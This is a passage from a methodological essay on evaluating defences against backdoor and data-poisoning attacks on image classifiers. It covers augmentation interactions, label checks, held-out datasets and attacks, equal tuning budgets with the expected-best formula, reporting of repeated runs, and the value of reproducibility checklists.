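In another invented case, attack success is 90% with neither augmentation nor the defence, 88% with augmentation alone, 89% with the defence alone and 30% with both. The defence cuts attack success by 1 point without augmentation (E₀) and by 58 points with it (E₁), so the interaction (I) is 57 points. The developer can fairly claim that the combination cuts attack success from 90% to 30%, but should add that neither part does much alone. Averaging the defence's two gains gives 29.5 points, which no user would see with or without augmentation.

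A defence may need augmentation, but its developer has to name the augmentation as part of the method, and the defence is unsuitable for any dataset where the augmentation is unsuitable. If this defence depends on flips, it is almost useless for road signs.

The interaction can also be negative, as when crops and a filter would each stop the same trigger. In both cases, the paper should print all four rates, partly because the size of an interaction depends on whether changes are measured in points or as proportions. A fall from 90% to 85% and a fall from 50% to 45% are both 5 points, but the first removes about 6% of the successful attacks and the second removes 10%. If the four rates are equally precise, measuring I as precisely as a single gain takes twice as many runs per rate. With only a few runs, it's safer to print the rates without claiming a small interaction.

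### Checking the labels by eye

The clean-accuracy check comes after training. A cheaper check can come before it, with people judging a sample of transformed images:

1. Take ten training images from each class and put them through the real training code, at the strength it will use.
2. Mix in ten unaltered images from each class.
3. Ask two people who know the classes to label every image from the dataset's own list, with "none of these" as an option. Don't show them the original labels.
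4. For each class, compare the error rate on altered and unaltered images.

The unaltered images are needed as a baseline because judges make mistakes and some dataset labels are wrong. If the judges disagree with the labels on 8% of the unaltered images and 9% of the cropped ones, cropping probably has little effect on whether the labels are correct.

Ten images per class are enough to catch a gross failure such as flipping a turn sign, which spoils every image. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the ten have a 97% chance of including at least one spoiled image if a transformation spoils 30% of the class, but only a 40% chance if it spoils 5%. This check will therefore often miss a crop that occasionally leaves only the wheel of a car.

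For a dataset with 40 classes, the whole check takes 1,600 judgements, or a little over two hours at five seconds each. With 1,000 classes, it would take about 55 hours. A small team can instead judge only the classes whose validation accuracy fell when the team switched on the augmentation.

Researchers have to repeat the check for every pairing of transformation and dataset, since a transformation that passes on CIFAR-10 may fail on digits. The check should also cover preprocessing and any transformation inside the defence, because shrinking a photograph of a sign can erase the arrow. Detectors of fake images also need the equal-processing test, because people can't see compression traces or other file history.

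### Fixing the selection rule in advance

The team should write down how it will choose settings and checkpoints before it runs the final attack. The rule should list the settings, their ranges, the number of trials, the score and what happens in a tie. For example:

We suggest trying 20 random settings for the defence, keeping those whose clean accuracy on validation images is within two points of the best, and choosing from these the one that best blocks a patch we planted ourselves.

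This rule uses only information that a real defender could have, and never the attack in the final results table. Following it makes the paper's reported result worse.

When a rule has a sharp limit, a few hundredths of a point can decide which setting it selects, as happened with Trap and Replace. Publishing the results of all 20 settings lets readers see whether the chosen one was typical of its neighbours, and needs no extra training. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) repeats an earlier suggestion to keep a time-stamped document of results throughout a project. This would also show that the researchers chose the rule before they saw the results.

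### Holding back a dataset and an attack

Even a careful team adjusts its defence to the test results it sees. If a defence fails on CIFAR-10 in March, the team changes it, and by June the defence suits CIFAR-10. So the team should set aside one dataset and one attack at the start and use neither until the defence is final.

The held-out dataset and attack should differ from the development data and attack in whatever the defence relies on. A filter that looks for unusual images should be tested on a dataset with more varied classes. A defence developed against a visible patch should be tested against an attack that is hard to see, or one that leaves the labels correct. Abad and colleagues advise testing attacks that are stealthy in different ways, such as in the pixels or in the model's internal features, rather than many similar ones. Only 9 of the 183 papers they surveyed measured how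 stealthy the attacks were.

The final test should cover all four pairings of old and new dataset with old and new attack. If the team tests only the new attack on the new dataset and the defence fails, it won't know whether the dataset or the attack caused the failure. Ideally, the team should also run the defence twice on the new dataset, once with the old settings and once with settings chosen again by the same selection rule. The difference between the two results shows how much performance a user loses by not retuning.

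If the defence fails on the held-out dataset and the team repairs it, that dataset has become a development dataset. The team can still publish the repaired version, but it should also publish the first result and find another dataset for the next final test. This is probably the hardest step to follow, because the team can no longer fix a bad result quietly.

An adaptive attack can't be held out in the same way, because the attacker designs it for this particular defence. It should be run last, once the defence is final, preferably by someone who didn't build the defence. Only about 58% of the defences in the survey were tested against one (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

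### Equal search budgets

The next step is to give every method, including the undefended model, the same number of search trials, because that number can change which method performs best. When Card and colleagues compared two text classifiers, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials each, but a neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. Papers rarely included enough detail to reveal such a reversal. Of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings found, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

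Card and colleagues propose reporting the expected best result for every budget up to the one actually used. Say a team has tried N random settings and sorted the scores upward, from v₁ to v_N. The expected best of n trials is

Σᵢ vᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ], with i running from 1 to N.

A score drawn at random from the list has probability i/N of being at most vᵢ, so the probability that all n draws are at most vᵢ is (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n are at most the next lower score gives the probability that the best draw is exactly vᵢ.

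For a small invented example, let the score be the percentage of attacks that a defence blocks, and let four random settings score 40, 50, 60 and 90. For n = 1, every score has a weight of 1/4, and the result is the plain average, 60. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is

(40 × 1 + 50 × 3 + 60 × 5 + 90 × 7)/16 = 70.

With n = 4 trials, the expected reported score is about 80. If a rival defence has the same range of scores, a team that gives its own defence four trials and the rival only one can expect to report 80 against 60, a 20-point lead even though the two methods are equally good.

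The formula needs independent random trials, so it doesn't apply to tuning by hand or to searches that learn from earlier trials. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) repeats the derivation because the original notation had inaccuracies.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the formula gives too low an answer on average, because it allows the same score to come up twice and so can miss the best one. Their alternative averages the best score over every group of n different trials, which gives 73.3 instead of 70 for n = 2 above. The *Show Your Work* team then compared the two versions on samples of 15 to 30 trials in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They recommend the original because the alternative, though correct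 on average, varies more and picked the wrong model more often.

The choice between formulas matters less than having enough trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same searches and reached different conclusions about whether one text classifier ever beat the other. Resampling the observed scores, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, doesn't make the comparison reliable. Tang and colleagues found that, for the best of 20 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

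Lourie and colleagues developed a way to draw reliable confidence bands around the whole curve of best score against tuning budget. They tentatively call the evidence strong if two methods' bands don't overlap for a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate, and weak if only one band does. Their worked example used 48 trials, which is more than many teams can run for every defence and dataset.

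Teams with less computing time can use a simpler rule from Card and colleagues. If a method wins with the smaller tuning budget, giving it more trials wouldn't change the conclusion, but if it wins with the larger budget, the extra tuning may be the reason. A developer should therefore give the baseline at least as many trials as the new defence. The comparison still won't be perfectly fair, because researchers have often narrowed the search ranges for older methods through years of trials that nobody can count.

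### Average runs and best runs

How to interpret repeated runs depends on who can repeat them. Suppose the same attack on a defended model succeeds 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 65% of the time in five runs.

A hospital that trains its model once wants to know how reliable the defence is. Mean attack success is 20%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, but it is more useful for the hospital to know that one run in five went badly wrong. With only five runs, it makes sense to report every result. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient can mislead for a strong defence. If attack success averages 1% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the coefficient is 200%, although the defence works well every time.

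A claim that a published model is secure should be judged by the attacker's best run, 65%, and the number of attempts it took. Qi and colleagues plot the average and full range of their five runs, so readers can see both the typical result and the attacker's best.

The expected-best formula can show how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. For the five runs above, it gives 20% for one attempt and 37% for three. However, the formula tends to underestimate, which is cautious when the score measures protection but makes the defence look stronger than it is when the score measures attack success. Tang and colleagues' alternative is noisier, but its higher estimate of 44% for three attempts makes it the better choice here. Neither version can predict the result of more attempts than the tester made.

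### What existing guidance covers

Most of these steps have some precedent. Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations, including public code, varied datasets, adaptive attacks, repeated runs, and tuning and validation on more than one dataset. They also ask researchers to report running time, which only about 5% of the papers did. In their guidelines for experiments, they also ask for equal tuning effort. None of the 11 recommendations would separate a defence's effect from that of augmentation, or reveal that a transformation had changed the labels.

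General checklists for machine-learning papers also help with part of the problem. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) prints all 19 items of a checklist used at four language-processing conferences. It covers the preprocessing steps, search ranges, number of trials and rule for choosing among them. A team that ran thirty trials for its own defence and only one for the baseline could still truthfully tick every box, but a reader would have a chance of noticing the difference.

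*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes two other checklists. The checklist at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, covers training details, error bars and computing resources. REFORMS, which 19 researchers from several fields drew up, has 32 items and also covers data leakage and the design of the evaluation. The paper objects that both rely on authors' own answers, and that someone who invented their results could fill in either one.

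Some evidence supports that concern. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but only 27.7% did when at least one reviewer had checked. In their own data, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers fell below the trend. They suspect that some of those papers' authors were just clicking through the form.

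It is less clear whether checklists change what researchers do. Magnusson and colleagues studied 10,405 checklist responses from 2020 and 2021, and compared those for accepted papers with the 50 papers from 2018 that Card and colleagues had examined. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced. But the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier figures came from reading the papers and the later ones from authors' claims. Reporting rates then barely changed across the four conferences the responses came from.

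A much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that checklists sped up improvement. It used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, but the rise began before the checklists. The researchers also compared the yearly rate of improvement for seven kinds of information before and after each conference introduced its checklist or guideline. The rate was higher afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, fewer than expected by chance.

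This is good evidence against a large general effect, but weak evidence against any effect at all. Some of the "after" periods cover only two years, and an item that most papers already include has little room to improve. There was also no comparison group of similar conferences without checklists.

The one exception was descriptions of hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers that included one had been growing by 0.8 points a year, and afterwards it grew by 11.7. That may be because naming a graphics card takes one sentence. If so, a checklist may do little to encourage steps that take weeks of computing, such as training two more kinds of model. Reviewers would probably have to ask for the results of those steps. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a paper.

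### The cost, and a smaller design

The obvious objection is that all this takes too much computing. Abad and colleagues' 170 days covered only their 2,798 successful runs. The whole project, including failed runs and preparation, used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs on ImageNet failed because they needed over 300 GB of memory. A rule that only rich laboratories can follow would stop other researchers from publishing good ideas.

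But those 170 days went on comparing 15 defences, and most papers introduce one. A thorough test of a single defence might use three datasets, four attacks, four kinds of model and ten runs of each combination, which makes 480 runs. Running the same models without an attack would add 120, and 50 search trials each for the defended and undefended models on each dataset would add 300. The average successful run took about an hour and a half, so these 900 runs would take about 55 days on one machine of the kind they used.

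A small team can keep the most important comparisons and do far less:

- Use two datasets of small images with different kinds of labels, such as CIFAR-10 for development and traffic signs as the held-out set.
- Use two attacks, one of them held out.
- Train all four kinds of model five times for each pairing of dataset and attack (80 runs).
- Train them twice on each dataset with no attack (16 runs).
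- Give the defended and undefended models ten search trials each on the development dataset (20 runs).

These 116 runs would take about a week at the same average speed, and probably less, since models train faster on small images than on ImageNet. The adaptive attack is extra work that depends more on someone's time and ingenuity than on the number of runs.

The team should first train the undefended model with augmentation, which can also save time. If the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, as Sleeper Agent did under Jin and colleagues' recipe, no defence can show much of a gain, and the team should find a stronger attack before testing any defences.

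The smaller design omits extra architectures, poisoning rates and rival defences, so it supports a narrower claim. It can detect only large gains. If attack success has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, as in the example above, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 16 points. With that much error, a 10-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance, though a 50-point gain would be clear. Ten search trials are also too few to rank two similar methods.

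Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, which could further reduce the work of testing because each team wouldn't have to rerun every older defence. This would work as long as the list records the complete recipe and new teams follow it. Otherwise, teams would again be comparing defences run with different pipelines.

Most of what a paper should report is already on the team's computers by the end of such a test:

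| What to report | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Attack success and clean accuracy for all four models, on every dataset | How much of the gain comes from the defence |
| Clean accuracy for each class, and with no attack | Whether the augmentation confuses classes, and what the defence costs ordinary users |
| Label-check results for each transformation and dataset | Whether the transformations suit the data |
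| The full recipe, with any values that changed between datasets | What "the same pipeline" means |
| The selection rule, its date and the information it used | Whether a user could have chosen the same settings |
| Search ranges, number of trials and all scores, for every method | Whether one method won through extra tuning |
| The first result on the held-out dataset and attack | How the defence does on problems it wasn't built for |
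| Every run, with the attacker's best result and number of attempts | Reliability for users and security against attackers |
| Running time and hardware, with and without the defence | Whether they can afford to use it |
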